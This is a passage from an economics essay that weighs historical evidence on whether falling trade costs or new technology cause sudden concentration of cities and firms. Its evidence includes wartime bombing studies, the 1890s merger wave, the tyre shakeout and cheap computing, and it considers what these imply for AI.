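All three products became ten times cheaper to ship, but only stoves pass the break point. Likewise, an estimate that AI cuts the cost of serving faraway clients by 90% is little help in predicting a sudden concentration unless we also know how large that cost was to begin with.

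In the earlier examples, the break point was 1.97 when σ was 4 but 1.46 when σ was 6. If trade costs fell by 1% a year, an economy whose products were close substitutes would reach its break point about 30 years after one whose products were more distinctive. A country also has many industries and routes, and a railway reaches some towns decades before others, so dozens of small jumps at different times could add up to a smooth national curve.

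A single jump could also look smooth, because people take time to move. In the earlier illustration with Krugman's model, a region just past the break point took about 37 years to grow from 51% to 55% of the workforce. A historian who saw this in four successive censuses would probably describe a gentle trend. It is just as easy to make the opposite error when records are far apart, because a steady change over 50 years can look abrupt if the only observations are at the start and end.

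Other things changed along with freight rates. The United States took in millions of immigrants, who influenced where factories first located. Technology moved industries too. After engineers in California and Texas invented the integrated circuit around 1959, American semiconductor production shifted away from Massachusetts and New York, and this shift can be explained without any change in transport costs.

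Rising productivity is a rival explanation that is especially hard to rule out. Tabuchi and colleagues cite Bairoch's rough estimate that productivity in developed Western countries rose 40- to 45-fold between 1700 and 1990. In their model, such a rise concentrates industry and can do so abruptly after a slow start, so even a clear jump in the historical record would not prove that cheap transport caused it. They add that this abruptness, like that in Krugman's model, depends on the extreme assumption that all firms and all people are alike.

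One prediction is that once trade costs fall past a threshold, industry should stay in the core even if those costs later rise part of the way back. This is harder to confuse with an ordinary trend, but these episodes offer little chance to check it because peacetime transport costs have mostly fallen for two centuries. Wars and closed borders come closer to testing it because they raise trade costs.

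The historical record therefore suggests that good access to customers and suppliers attracted industry, strongly in the United States and more weakly in Britain. No data series examined here shows an identifiable jump, but most would probably not have shown one even if it had occurred.

### A model for 1900

Crafts and Klein report that Krugman himself suggested in 2011 that models of this kind may be more relevant to the era of the manufacturing belt than to today. Evidence on trade within the United States is consistent with this view. In 1949 the belt still sold much of its output to the rest of the country, and trade between states was closely related to how concentrated their industries were. By 2007 that relationship had disappeared.

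But his doubt may apply more to factories than to clustering in general. While manufacturing spread out, business services such as finance, law and consulting became more clustered. In 1910 they employed 6.2% of workers in the largest American metropolitan areas and 4.4% of workers outside metropolitan areas. By 1995 the shares were 21.3% and 9.1%. These services have become steadily more concentrated since 1980 and are now more clustered than manufacturing, even though telephones, computers and the internet made it far easier to serve clients at a distance.

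AI systems are beginning to do these kinds of work, so the recent history of that work may be a better guide than the railway age. It suggests that cheaper communication can accompany concentration for decades, though it doesn't establish that one caused the other. Services also grew unevenly across the old industrial centres, replacing the lost factories in Boston but not in Detroit.

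## Whether large shocks move cities and industries for good

Transport costs fell slowly while much else changed, so their history can't show whether a threshold exists. Wars provide a different kind of evidence. If an economy has several stable patterns, as Krugman's model does between its break and sustain points, a large enough temporary shock should move it permanently from one to another. If it has only one, activity should return to that pattern after the shock.

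### How the test works

The shock must be large, because small ones die out in either case. In the earlier example of Krugman's model at T = 1.7, a region with half the manufacturing workers would have to lose about 80% of them, while the other region lost none, to end the even split for good.

Davis and Weinstein, economists at Columbia University, turned this idea into a statistical test using the bombing of Japan in the Second World War. They measured a city's size as the logarithm of its share of the national total, so a fall of 20 points followed by a rise of 20 points brings it back to where it started. The table shows two invented economies. In the first, each city has one stable size. In the second, a city that loses more than 50 points settles at a new stable size 55 points below the old one.

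| Change during the war | Later change, one stable size | Later change, two stable sizes |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | +20 | +20 |
| −40 | +40 | +40 |
| −60 | +60 | +5 |
| −80 | +80 | +25 |

The simplest test fits a single line through all the cities:

growth after the war = a + b × (growth during the war).

Cities fully recover if b is −1, and their losses are permanent if b is 0. In the table, b is −1 in the first economy. It is about 0.1 in the second because the two hardest-hit cities recover so little.

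A slope of −1 does not prove that there is only one stable size, since cities that never reach the threshold will also recover fully. In the second economy, the slope is −1 among the cities on each side of the threshold, but the hard-hit cities lie on a separate, lower line. A sharper test is therefore to check for parallel lines.

Wartime growth also depended on things other than bombing. A city with an unusually large population in 1940 might have shrunk by 1947 even if it had not been bombed. Davis and Weinstein therefore use only the part of wartime growth that they can predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head.

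### Japan's cities and industries

American bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities, and the median target lost half its buildings. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein applied the single-line test to the populations of 303 cities. They estimated b at −1.05 for growth up to 1960, so the typical city had regained its relative size within 15 years of the war's end. After adjusting for each city's prewar growth, they estimated that the recovery was 76% complete by 1960 and fully complete by 1965. The 95% interval for the 1965 estimate is roughly −1.35 to −0.71. Government rebuilding grants explain little of the recovery. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the grants added less than one percentage point to growth of 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960.

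Perhaps people returned because these cities were their homes rather than because the locations had any advantage. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population, and most of those who left were refugees. This explanation works less well for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% and 8.5% of residents. Many Japanese feared radiation, and both cities had neighbours of similar size that could have absorbed their people. Both still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer than most cities.

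Harbours and flat land might fix a city's total size without determining what it makes. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2008) therefore tests eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities. Japan's manufacturing output fell by 87% between 1941 and 1946, and the losses were very uneven. In Nagoya between 1938 and 1948, machinery output fell by more than 35% relative to the national industry, while the city's share of metals output rose by 64%. If history determined which city made what, such differences could have lasted.

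Davis and Weinstein fitted between one and four parallel lines and compared the fits using a criterion that penalises extra lines. A single line scored best for both total manufacturing and the separate industries. For city populations, two lines scored slightly better, but they implied that harder-hit cities ended up larger, which contradicts a model in which bombing pushes cities into decline. Davis and Weinstein concluded that a single stable pattern fits the data best.

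The result for separate industries is less clear than this conclusion suggests. The typical industry had recovered only about 66% of its lost share by 1969, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out full recovery. When Hiroshima is excluded, the estimate is 75%, and full recovery can't be ruled out. When Davis and Weinstein fitted two lines to the data instead of one, the hardest-hit 15% of cases ended up about 35% smaller than the others, relative to their pre-war shares.

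They rejected this version partly because one line scored slightly better on the criterion, and partly because the numbers contradict each other. The estimated threshold is a loss of 49%, so an industry only 35% below its old size would be back on the safe side and should recover completely. They suggest that the worst-hit places took longer to recover. That is plausible, but an industry still a third smaller more than 20 years later is weak evidence that everything returns.

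The 2002 paper also tracks the population of 39 Japanese regions over 8,000 years, using counts of archaeological sites for the earliest periods. The most densely populated regions in 1600 were largely the same in 1998, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the five largest regions' share of the population rose from 18% in 1872 to 41% in 1998. Davis and Weinstein infer that natural advantages determine which places are dense, while increasing returns determine how much denser they are than the rest. If they are right, a new technology could heavily concentrate an economy without changing which regions lead. These figures don't show whether the increase was sudden, because the only one between 1872 and 1998 is for 1920, when the share was 25%.

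### Different answers from Germany

*The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2003) applied the single-line test to 103 German cities. Bombing destroyed about 40% of the homes in the larger cities and almost 80% of Würzburg. West German cities tended to return to their earlier relative sizes, but East German cities did not. Brakman and colleagues think the most likely reason is the difference between the two economic systems.

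A temporary shock can also have a permanent effect without any agglomeration force. Suppose a house in a declining city sells for 80 but costs 100 to build. People will keep living in the existing houses, but nobody will replace one that a bomb destroys, so the city stays smaller. A city's failure to recover therefore does not prove that it crossed a threshold of the kind in Krugman's model.

Two years later, the same three economists and Maarten Bosker published *Looking for Multiple Equilibria when Geography Matters* (Bosker, Brakman and colleagues, 2005). They found evidence of two stable equilibria in German city growth, but the evidence was weaker when they ignored the links between cities.

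Links between cities plausibly affect recovery. A damaged city next to an undamaged one still has customers and suppliers nearby, but it also has a rival that can take its firms. If its neighbours burned too, it has neither the nearby customers and suppliers nor the rival. Davis and Weinstein's test assumes that a city's recovery depends only on its own loss and that the same percentage loss is critical everywhere, so it could miss a threshold that depends on damage to neighbouring cities.

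Germany is a harder place to run the test because the bombing was not the only shock. Armies fought in some cities, millions of refugees arrived from further east, and the country split in two. Later economic changes also make the effect of the bombing harder to isolate. Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Reversion of the German City System After WWII*, points out that the Ruhr's coal industry began to decline around the 1960s. If a bombed coal city failed to return to its pre-war trend, the cause could be cheap oil rather than the bombing. A later boom could also hide a lasting loss from the bombing.

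In *Mean Reversion of the German City System After the WWII Bombing*, Nguyen, Brakman and colleagues (2024) compare each of 53 West German cities with a "synthetic" city, a weighted average of American cities that resembled it before the war. The synthetic city's later growth gives a rough estimate of how the German city would have grown without the bombing. They find that 50% to 70% of the German cities returned to the path of their synthetic city. The rest divided about evenly between cities that ended up larger and cities that ended up smaller.

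That even split is hard to explain with a threshold, since bombing should only push cities downwards. Refugees, politics or imperfect comparisons seem more likely explanations. The results are also sensitive to how the method is applied. Nguyen's preliminary 2019 draft found a permanent effect on most of the cities.

### Bombed districts in Vietnam

The United States dropped at least three times as much ordnance by weight in the Vietnam War as in the Second World War. About 70% of the ordnance dropped on Vietnam hit a tenth of its districts. In Quang Tri province, just south of the border between North and South Vietnam, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

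*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) examines whether the bombing left the worst-hit districts permanently poorer. Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could mislead if the bombers had chosen districts that were already poor. The heaviest bombing was near the 17th parallel, which foreign powers had picked as the border in 1954 for reasons unrelated to local prospects. Miguel and Roland therefore used a district's distance from that line to predict how heavily it was bombed.

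"The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam", by Miguel and Roland, studied 584 districts and found no lasting harm to consumption, poverty rates, electricity supply, literacy or population density by 2002. Consumption was still somewhat lower in heavily bombed districts in the early 1990s, but it then grew faster there. In a 2023 corrigendum, Miguel and Roland fixed an error that had placed districts about two degrees too far north, and the main findings hardly changed.

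This is good evidence against a local poverty trap, in which people become too poor to save and rebuild. It is weaker evidence about clusters of industry, since Vietnam was overwhelmingly rural and had few clusters to lose. The state also invested more in heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s, so they did not recover through market forces alone. Comparing districts also cannot detect harm to the whole country.

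Laos may be a counterexample. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia 2021) contrasts the "devastating legacy" of American bombing there with the studies that find recovery. But many of the bombs failed to explode and still make farmland dangerous. Lasting poverty there would show that the damage never ended, which is different from a temporary shock having a permanent effect.

### Activity that never went back

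Berlin was Germany's main air hub before the Second World War. After the country's division the hub moved to Frankfurt, and it has stayed there since reunification in 1990. A hub's many connecting flights attract airlines, which is an agglomeration force. Building a hub also involves large sunk costs. If the possible sites are similar enough in population and location, more than one could be a stable home for the hub.

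This is the clearest case of a permanent move, but hubs are unusual. An airline gains by connecting its passengers in one place, so either most of a hub moves or none of it does, whereas bookkeepers and factories can spread across cities. Germany's division also lasted more than 40 years, long enough for Frankfurt to build the runways, terminals and routes that now keep the hub there.

Most West German cities had no hub to lose, so Germany's division affected them more like a rise in trade costs. In *The Costs of Remoteness*, Redding and Sturm (2006) found that population grew substantially more slowly in West German cities near the new border than in other West German cities, which they attribute to the loss of nearby customers and suppliers in the East. The finding supports the agglomeration forces in Krugman's model, but a closed border can slow growth nearby even if there is no threshold.

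Much older causes can still affect where people live. Before railways, boats on many American rivers had to stop at rapids so that porters could carry the cargo around them. Towns grew up at these portage sites, including Richmond in Virginia and Louisville in Kentucky. Nobody has needed the porters for well over a century. As Redding summarises, Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found in 2012 that the sites have had a permanent effect on where economic activity takes place.

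Unlike a bombed city, a portage town lost its original reason to exist but kept its people. If natural advantages alone determined where cities are, these towns should have shrunk. Old houses and roads could explain a slow decline, but they wear out, and people must repeatedly choose to replace them in the same place. They plausibly do so because other people and firms are already there.

In 2018, the economists Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch studied an even longer history. Britain and France both had Roman towns, but when the western empire collapsed, town life temporarily ended in Britain and continued in France. Medieval towns were more often on Roman sites in France than in Britain, and the difference persists today. The new British towns had better access to the sea, just as trade by ship was becoming important, while many French towns remained in places that had suited Roman needs.

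In Britain, a large enough collapse did change the pattern of towns for good, but it took the end of urban life across a whole province, probably for generations, rather than a few years of destruction. The French towns also show that an inefficient pattern can last more than a thousand years.

### Why bombing is a weak test of thresholds

Bombing destroys only some of what keeps people and firms in a city. Davis and Weinstein report that Japan lost about 34% of its industrial machinery and 25% of its buildings between 1935 and 1945, but only 7% of its railways and 3.5% of its bridges. In Hiroshima, trains were running again within hours of the atomic bomb. A family whose house burned down usually still owned the land under it. A manufacturer in Osaka and its old suppliers, customers and workers each knew where the others were likely to return.

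These expectations matter most if several patterns are stable. In the example of the two bars, suppose a fire closes the crowded one for a month. When it reopens, the regulars may all go back because each expects the others to, even though they would have been just as happy to stay across the street. An observer who saw this complete recovery might conclude that the bar had some natural advantage.

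Even a large loss can also be too small to move an industry for good. Suppose trade costs are below the break point, and rents keep 5% of industry in the periphery while the core has 95%. In a symmetric model the tipping point is an even split, so the core would have to lose about 95% of its industry before the periphery overtook it. A loss of half, like that of the median Japanese target, would leave the core far ahead. The bombing is therefore a better test for cities such as Hiroshima, which had rivals of similar size.

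Agglomeration forces were present in wartime Japan. Between October 1944 and July 1945, output fell by a quarter at plants in cities that escaped bombing, by just over half at undamaged plants in bombed cities, and by nearly three quarters at plants that bombs had hit. Davis and Weinstein attribute much of the difference between the first two groups to the loss of nearby suppliers. So either the links to suppliers were too weak to create a second stable pattern, or the bombing did not push cities far enough to reach it.

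A more basic limitation is that bombing moves activity while leaving trade costs roughly the same, whereas a jump in Krugman's model happens because trade costs change. At T = 2.2, an even split is the only stable pattern, so a bombed region would recover completely from any loss. The same economy would still collapse into a core and a periphery if T later fell below 1.63. Even perfect recovery in 1960 would therefore be weak evidence of what happens when the cost of serving distant customers falls to a level no economy has experienced.

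Davis and Weinstein warn governments not to expect a small, temporary subsidy to change a region's industries permanently, since even the wartime bombing of Japanese cities usually failed to do so.

### Measuring the gains from clustering

A more direct approach is to estimate how much a place gains from each additional factory, and whether that gain depends on how many it already has. The economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti did this in a 2014 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal programme that from 1933 brought dams, cheap electricity and roads to a poor part of the American South. They compared the region with others where politicians had proposed similar authorities but Congress never approved them.

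The TVA raised employment in both farming and manufacturing. The gains in farming disappeared after the subsidies ended, but manufacturing continued to grow faster than in the comparison regions for decades. This lasting effect is what one would expect if factories attract other factories.

Kline and Moretti then tested whether a given percentage increase in manufacturing density raises productivity more in some places than in others. A "big push" policy depends on such a difference. If the gains are small in an empty region but large once it has enough factories, a subsidy can build the region up to the point where it grows by itself. They found that the gain was about the same in places with few factories as in places with many, so losses in the rest of the country cancelled out the Tennessee Valley's gains from clustering.

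In the earlier formula for many unequal places, *a* is the gain from having others nearby and β is the effect of rents and tastes that push people apart. If neither changes with a place's size, an even split and a concentrated pattern cannot both be stable under the same conditions. Both patterns are stable between the break and sustain points, which requires *a* or β to change with size.

This is probably the best evidence against a hidden threshold in American manufacturing, but finding no difference does not prove that the gains are equal, and a threshold could lie outside the range of densities that the data cover. Even if *a* is the same everywhere, AI could still cause heavy but smooth concentration by raising it to just below β.

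Allen and Donaldson's estimates for the United States suggest a larger role for history than the evidence from Japan does. Using data from 1800 to 2000, they find that small differences in past conditions can have large effects on where activity is located, both today and in the long run, and on how productive the whole economy is. The two sets of results may differ because history matters more while a pattern of activity is forming than after it is established. Japan's bombed cities kept their railways, landowners and reputations, while an American county that failed to attract settlers in 1800 never acquired them.

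If so, industries that AI frees to relocate would resemble the counties of 1800 more than the Japanese cities of 1945, and early differences between places could have lasting effects. The change still need not be sudden, because in Allen and Donaldson's model places that fall behind do so over generations.

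## Sudden consolidation among firms and the effect of cheap computing

The histories of places contain few clear jumps, but whole industries have sometimes consolidated within a few years. *The Merger Movement from 1895 through 1920* (Nelson, 1959) counts 69 American manufacturing and mining firms that disappeared into mergers in 1897, and 1,208 in 1899. The number then fell, averaging 100 a year between 1905 and 1914. *Factories of Ideas?* (Creanza, 2025) puts the assets that merged in 1899 at 12.5% of national output, the equivalent of about $3.7 trillion today.

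### The American merger wave

Most of these mergers joined direct competitors. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, counts about 1,800 firms that merged into nearly 160 such combinations between 1896 and 1904. Nelson's ten-year total of 3,012 is higher partly because it includes firms that larger companies bought one at a time. Lamoreaux conservatively estimates that about a third of the combinations started with more than 70% of their market, and half with more than 40%.

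A merger can raise concentration overnight. If ten equal firms share an industry and seven of them combine, the HHI goes from 1,000 to 5,200 on the day the owners sign the contract. The technology, customers and factories are the same as the day before. So the suddenness of the wave doesn't by itself mean that the most efficient firm size had changed.

Historians have proposed several causes, including the growth of a national market. Railways and the telegraph forced manufacturers that had once had a region to themselves to compete with distant rivals, and the manufacturers merged to escape that competition. This explanation is the most relevant to AI because, if it is right, a fall in the cost of reaching distant customers led to a sudden rise of giant firms. The table shows the mergers alongside Nelson's figures for rail freight.

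| Years | Firms lost to mergers | Cost of moving a ton one mile by rail, at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1895–96 | 69 | 0.81 cents |
| 1897–98 | 372 | 0.75 cents |
| 1899–1900 | 1,548 | 0.73 cents |
| 1901–02 | 802 | 0.76 cents |
| 1903–04 | 221 | 0.78 cents |
| 1905–06 | 354 | 0.75 cents |

Nelson (1959), in *The First Merger Wave*, doubts that transport was the cause. Freight rates fell by 41% between 1882 and 1900, and relative to other prices they kept falling at about the same pace until 1916, with no sharp break around 1900. This objection is weak if a threshold exists, because in Krugman's model a smooth fall in transport costs (T) produces the jump.

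His comparison of industries is harder to rebut. Industries with high transport costs merged slightly less than those with low ones, and across 20 industries, mergers were more common where producers were already close together. If cheap freight had destroyed local monopolies, both patterns should have been the reverse, though the sample is small. The timing also counts against the transport explanation. Tobacco, steel and farm machinery had very different shipping costs, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had all reached their thresholds within the same five years.

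### Price wars, courts and share prices

In *The Great Merger Movement*, a summary of her 1985 book on the subject, Lamoreaux attributes the mergers to a particular sequence of events. New mass-production methods required expensive plant, many of the industries that used them grew extremely fast after 1887, and then a deep depression began in 1893.

High fixed costs make a slump dangerous because they can push firms into a price war. Suppose a nail mill owes $50,000 a year in interest and upkeep whether or not it runs, and pays $1 in wages and materials for each keg of nails. At $1.50 a keg, it breaks even on sales of 100,000. In a slump, its sales drop to 70,000 and it loses $15,000. If it alone cuts its price to $1.40 and wins back its old volume, it loses only $10,000, so it cuts. The other mills have the same incentive. When all of them charge $1.40 and each still sells 70,000 kegs, each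 loses $22,000 and has a reason to cut again. The price can keep falling until it is close to $1.

Fixed costs alone don't explain which industries merged. In *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904*, Lamoreaux compares makers of steel wire nails, who consolidated, with makers of steel rails, who did not. She attributes the difference to the nail industry's rapid growth. Its firms were new, customers had no settled loyalties, and nobody yet knew how a rival would respond to a price cut.

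Firms tried to agree on prices before they tried merging, but the agreements kept collapsing. John D. Rockefeller of Standard Oil called them "ropes of sand". The law then gave owners a further reason to merge. As Creanza explains, court rulings from 1895 onwards established that the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law of 1890, prohibited cartels but still allowed mergers, so competitors who couldn't legally fix a price together could do so by becoming one company. But American law can't fully explain the mergers, because Britain had a merger wave at almost the same time. The British wave also counts against the railway explanation, since Britain had built most of its network decades earlier.

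Share prices probably determined exactly when the mergers happened. Owners were more willing to exchange their firms for shares when they could sell those shares at a good price. Nelson found that quarterly merger activity correlated at 0.61 with share prices and only 0.26 with industrial production. After he controlled for share prices, the correlation with production was slightly negative.

The depression made owners want to merge, the courts made merging the legal way to restrain competition, and the stock market's recovery made it affordable. Nothing about the wave suggests that very large firms had suddenly become more efficient than smaller ones.

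### Few of the giants lasted

Most of the combinations did not keep their markets, which is evidence against the idea that they formed because size had become an advantage. When they raised prices, new firms entered and took their customers. Lamoreaux found that most combinations were less efficient than these new rivals.

*The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929* (Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat, 1984) follows 42 once-dominant manufacturers as their market shares fell. It argues that the decline may have been profitable. A company with 80% of a market can charge high prices for years while rivals slowly grow, and this may earn it more than a price low enough to keep them out. The company loses share more slowly when it is harder for rivals to enter. Much of the concentration that the merger wave suddenly created therefore disappeared gradually.

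Lamoreaux cites two other tests of how the giants fared. Of 136 mergers powerful enough at the start to influence their markets, 37% failed completely and 44% succeeded, judged by their earnings up to 1932. Among the hundred largest American firms of 1903, two thirds had closed or shrunk in real terms within about two decades. But more than 90% of the hundred largest firms of 1919 still had at least their original real assets half a century later. The survivors had learned to protect themselves with brands, research laboratories and control of raw materials. US Steel, for example, kept its leading position for decades because it owned so much of the country's iron ore.

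Creanza found some evidence against the view that the merged giants were inefficient. Merged firms that already held patents went on to produce about four times as many patents as before, relative to similar firms that had not merged, largely because they set up research laboratories. Size may therefore have become an advantage after the mergers, even though it hadn't caused them. The study can't separate the effect of being large from the effect of having fewer competitors, and patents are an imperfect measure of efficiency.

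Two companies that grew before the wave fit the models' mechanisms more closely. Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. Lamoreaux follows research that attributes this growth mainly to secret discounts from railways, since Standard's refineries were already larger than efficiency required. Standard used its discounts to force rivals to sell out, and each purchase gave it more oil to ship and a stronger claim to discounts. That loop can turn a small lead into a monopoly without any technical advantage. An AI company that bought enough computing to demand better terms than its rivals could benefit from a similar loop.

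Meatpacking is the better example of falling trade costs. In the 1870s, cattle still travelled east alive and local butchers slaughtered them. Gustavus Swift had an engineer design a refrigerated railway car, then bought rights to harvest ice and built a chain of ice stations along the route. Dressed beef from the Midwest could then undercut local butchers a thousand miles away, but only a company with its own cars, ice and distributors could supply it. By 1887 Swift and three others sold about 85% of the dressed beef that crossed state lines. The top five still had 81% in 1916–17. Cheaper transport and high fixed costs produced lasting concentration within roughly a decade, although price-fixing by the packers also contributed.

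### The tyre shakeout

An industry can also lose most of its firms without mergers. About 275 American companies made tyres at the peak in 1922, and around 50 were left by the mid-1930s. On average, more than a tenth of the remaining firms disappeared each year.

Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, explain this shakeout with a model in which an invention opens up a better way to produce, firms enter hoping to master it, and those that fail leave. Their estimates suggest that the exits resulted from the Banbury mixer, a machine for mixing rubber that dates from 1916, rather than from changes in car sales.

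An invention that raises the efficient size of a firm can cause sudden consolidation. Suppose 200 firms each make 10,000 tyres a year, and a new machine lets a firm that masters it make 100,000 at a lower cost per tyre. If customers buy 2 million tyres in total, each success leaves room for ten fewer small firms. After ten successes, 110 firms remain, ten large and a hundred small. After 20, only the 20 large firms are left, though lower prices would increase sales and leave room for a few more. No firm needs to collude or have market power for this to happen. The speed of the consolidation depends on how fast firms learn to use the machine.

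Other economists think the shakeout needed no single invention. In *The Life Cycle of the U.S. Tire Industry*, Carree and Thurik (2000) model it as the result of a gradual fall in unit costs. New firms keep entering while costs and profit margins are high. As costs fall and competition squeezes margins, the market has less room for the small firms on its fringe, until they leave faster than new ones enter. In the model, the number of firms grows for years and then drops steeply, even though costs fall smoothly.

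Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons offer an alternative explanation, in which size and research reinforce each other. A firm that sells a million tyres gains ten times as much from a one-cent saving per tyre as a firm that sells 100,000, so it spends more on finding such savings. Early entrants grow first and stay ahead, and eventually new entrants can't catch up. If this is right, early entrants should survive longer than late ones throughout the industry's history, and Klepper and Simons found that they did. The cord tyre, a more durable design that spread around 1920, may also have contributed by first drawing firms in and then driving out those that were slow to make it.

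The theories disagree about whether the tyre industry crossed a threshold, but in all of them the efficient size of a firm rose and then levelled off. Dozens of firms survived, though a few dominated. By contrast, in the model of Imas and colleagues, the efficient size of an AI firm is unlimited above the coordination threshold.

### Cheap computing and the largest firms

Computers are the closest precedent for machine cognition, since they also process information and have been getting cheaper for decades. Concentration rose over the same period. Equitable Growth (2017), a research organisation, summarises work by David Autor and four co-authors on 676 American industries between 1982 and 2012. The average share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms rose in each of six broad sectors. It rose from 38% to 43% in manufacturing and from 24% to 35% in finance.

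In a 2020 paper, the same economists attributed much of this to "superstar" firms, which were already more productive than their rivals. When customers can compare sellers more easily, a given advantage wins more sales. In a market where σ is 5, a firm with 10% lower costs sells about 52% more than its rival by value. If σ rises to 8, it sells about 109% more. Closer substitutes make it harder for one region to hold all the industry in Krugman's model, but they help the best firm grow when firms differ in ability.

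Concentration was rising long before computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found in *100 years of rising corporate concentration* that the top 1% of American corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Cheap computing might explain part of the later rise but not the earlier one.

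The table compares the pace of these changes with Standard Oil's.

| Share | Start | End | Average rise a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms, manufacturing industries, 1982–2012 | 38% | 43% | 0.2 points |
| Four largest firms, finance industries, 1982–2012 | 24% | 35% | 0.4 points |
| Top 1% of corporations, all corporate assets, 1930s–2010s | 70% | 97% | 0.3 points |
| Standard Oil, US petroleum industry, 1870s | 4% | 90% | About 9 points |

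None of the modern series looks like a jump, although averages over hundreds of industries could hide jumps in a few of them. The series are also rough measures of concentration. The top 1% contains more companies when the number of corporations grows, so its share can rise even if no large company gets larger. This may be one reason Lamoreaux, who reviews studies using other measures, sees no clear trend in overall concentration in the first half of the twentieth century. Industry statistics are rough because official industries often don't match markets. Glass and plastic soft-drink bottles compete but belong to different industries, while a single category includes sunscreen, deodorant and hair dye. Some of the increase since 1982, especially in manufacturing, came from mergers rather than from the best firms winning customers.

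Larger shares also don't prove that firms gained market power. ITIF's *Corporate Concentration Is Good for Productivity and Wages* (2024) cites a finding by Kwon and co-authors that the profit rates of the top 1% of firms have stayed about the same in several sectors since the 1960s, while their share of receipts rose. ITIF, a think tank that argues in favour of large firms, infers that these firms passed their savings on to customers. Stable profit rates fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the firms had gained market power and let their costs rise.

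### Chains that spread out as they grow

National figures can also misrepresent local competition. In *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg studied American employers between 1977 and 2013. They found that national concentration rose mainly in services, retail and wholesale, and that the leading firms grew by entering more local markets, not by becoming much bigger in each one. They suggest that new technologies with a high fixed cost, such as a computer system for managing stock, lowered the cost of running each additional branch.

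Suppose a hundred towns each have four equal, independent cafés. The HHI is 2,500 in each town and 25 nationally. A chain then opens one café in every town and takes a fifth of the customers. The national HHI rises to 416, and the local HHI falls to 2,000. Customers have more choice than before, although one company now makes a fifth of all sales. If AI follows this pattern, it could concentrate ownership without moving much work.

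In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (2024), Danial Lashkari, Arthur Bauer and Jocelyn Boussard looked more directly at computing, using data on French firms' spending on hardware and software. They found that larger firms in an industry used information technology more intensively than smaller ones. They argue that it helps firms deal with the organisational difficulties of being large, which Coase thought limited their growth. If so, cheaper computing favours large firms even though all firms pay the same price for it. Cheaper cognition might improve coordination in the same way, a possibility that the model by Imas and colleagues leaves out.

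Suppose information technology makes up 4% of a large firm's costs and 2% of a small firm's. If its price halves, the large firm saves 2% and the small one 1%. With σ = 5, this 1% cost advantage raises the large firm's sales by about 4% relative to the small firm's. A second halving has about half the effect if the firms keep buying the same equipment, because the equipment is now a smaller part of their costs. Lashkari and colleagues estimate that firms can replace other inputs with information technology only to a limited extent. The advantage would then grow smoothly, but by less with each halving. AI could work differently if it can replace most of a firm's workers, because its share of costs might then rise as its price fell.

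### Bookkeepers in expensive cities

Cheap computing also changed what people do in different cities. The American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026) describes a study by Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro, which used data on technology spending at more than 200,000 American workplaces in 2015. Firms in cities with expensive housing spent more on information technology per worker. Those cities also had faster losses of routine office jobs, such as bookkeeper, administrative assistant and data entry clerk. In 1990 these jobs made up a larger share of employment in high-rent cities than elsewhere, but by 2015 they made up a smaller share.

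This is because a computer costs about the same everywhere, while a bookkeeper in New York needs a salary that covers New York rent. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.5 between information technology and routine office workers, so when technology becomes 1% cheaper relative to these workers, firms use about 2.5% more of it per worker. For scientists, engineers and similar workers, the estimate is 0.87, and better technology complements their work.

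The same cut in the price of computing has a larger effect in a city with higher wages. Suppose wages are 60% higher in an expensive city than in a cheap one, and each city has a fixed amount of bookkeeping to do. A unit of computing initially costs four times as much as a bookkeeper in the cheap city, and then its price falls by 65%. If the elasticity of substitution between people and computers is 2.5 and the two have equal weight, firms cut their bookkeepers by about 45% in the cheap city and about 62% in the expensive one. In the earlier case of identical regions, the saving was equal everywhere and had no effect on location. When wages differ, the same price cut saves firms more in the expensive city.

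Eeckhout and colleagues use a 65% fall in information technology prices from 1990 to 2015. When they simulate an economy in which those prices stayed at their 1990 level, about 30% of the decline in routine office work in expensive cities relative to cheap ones disappears, so other causes must account for the remaining 70%. The result depends on a model in which firms respond smoothly to prices, so it can't show whether any city passed a threshold.

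Over these 25 years, cheaper information technology pushed bookkeeping and other routine work out of expensive cities, where high-paid work was concentrated, and made the engineers and scientists there more valuable. Inequality has grown faster in large cities than in small ones since the 1970s, even as routine work spread out. Hedtrich expects the effects of AI to be particularly strong in expensive cities too. But AI may not divide workers in the same way, since it can already do some of the work of the engineers whom earlier technology helped.

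AI could also affect firms much faster than cheap computers did. A 65% fall in price over 25 years is about 4% a year. At Zhu's rate for AI, the same fall would take about two years, and at Epoch AI's rate about five months. These are prices of different things, and organisations may not be able to adjust that quickly. Still, the slow response to cheap computers is only weak evidence that the response to AI would be slow.

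### Consolidation after a crash

A bust, as well as falling costs, could produce giant AI firms. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

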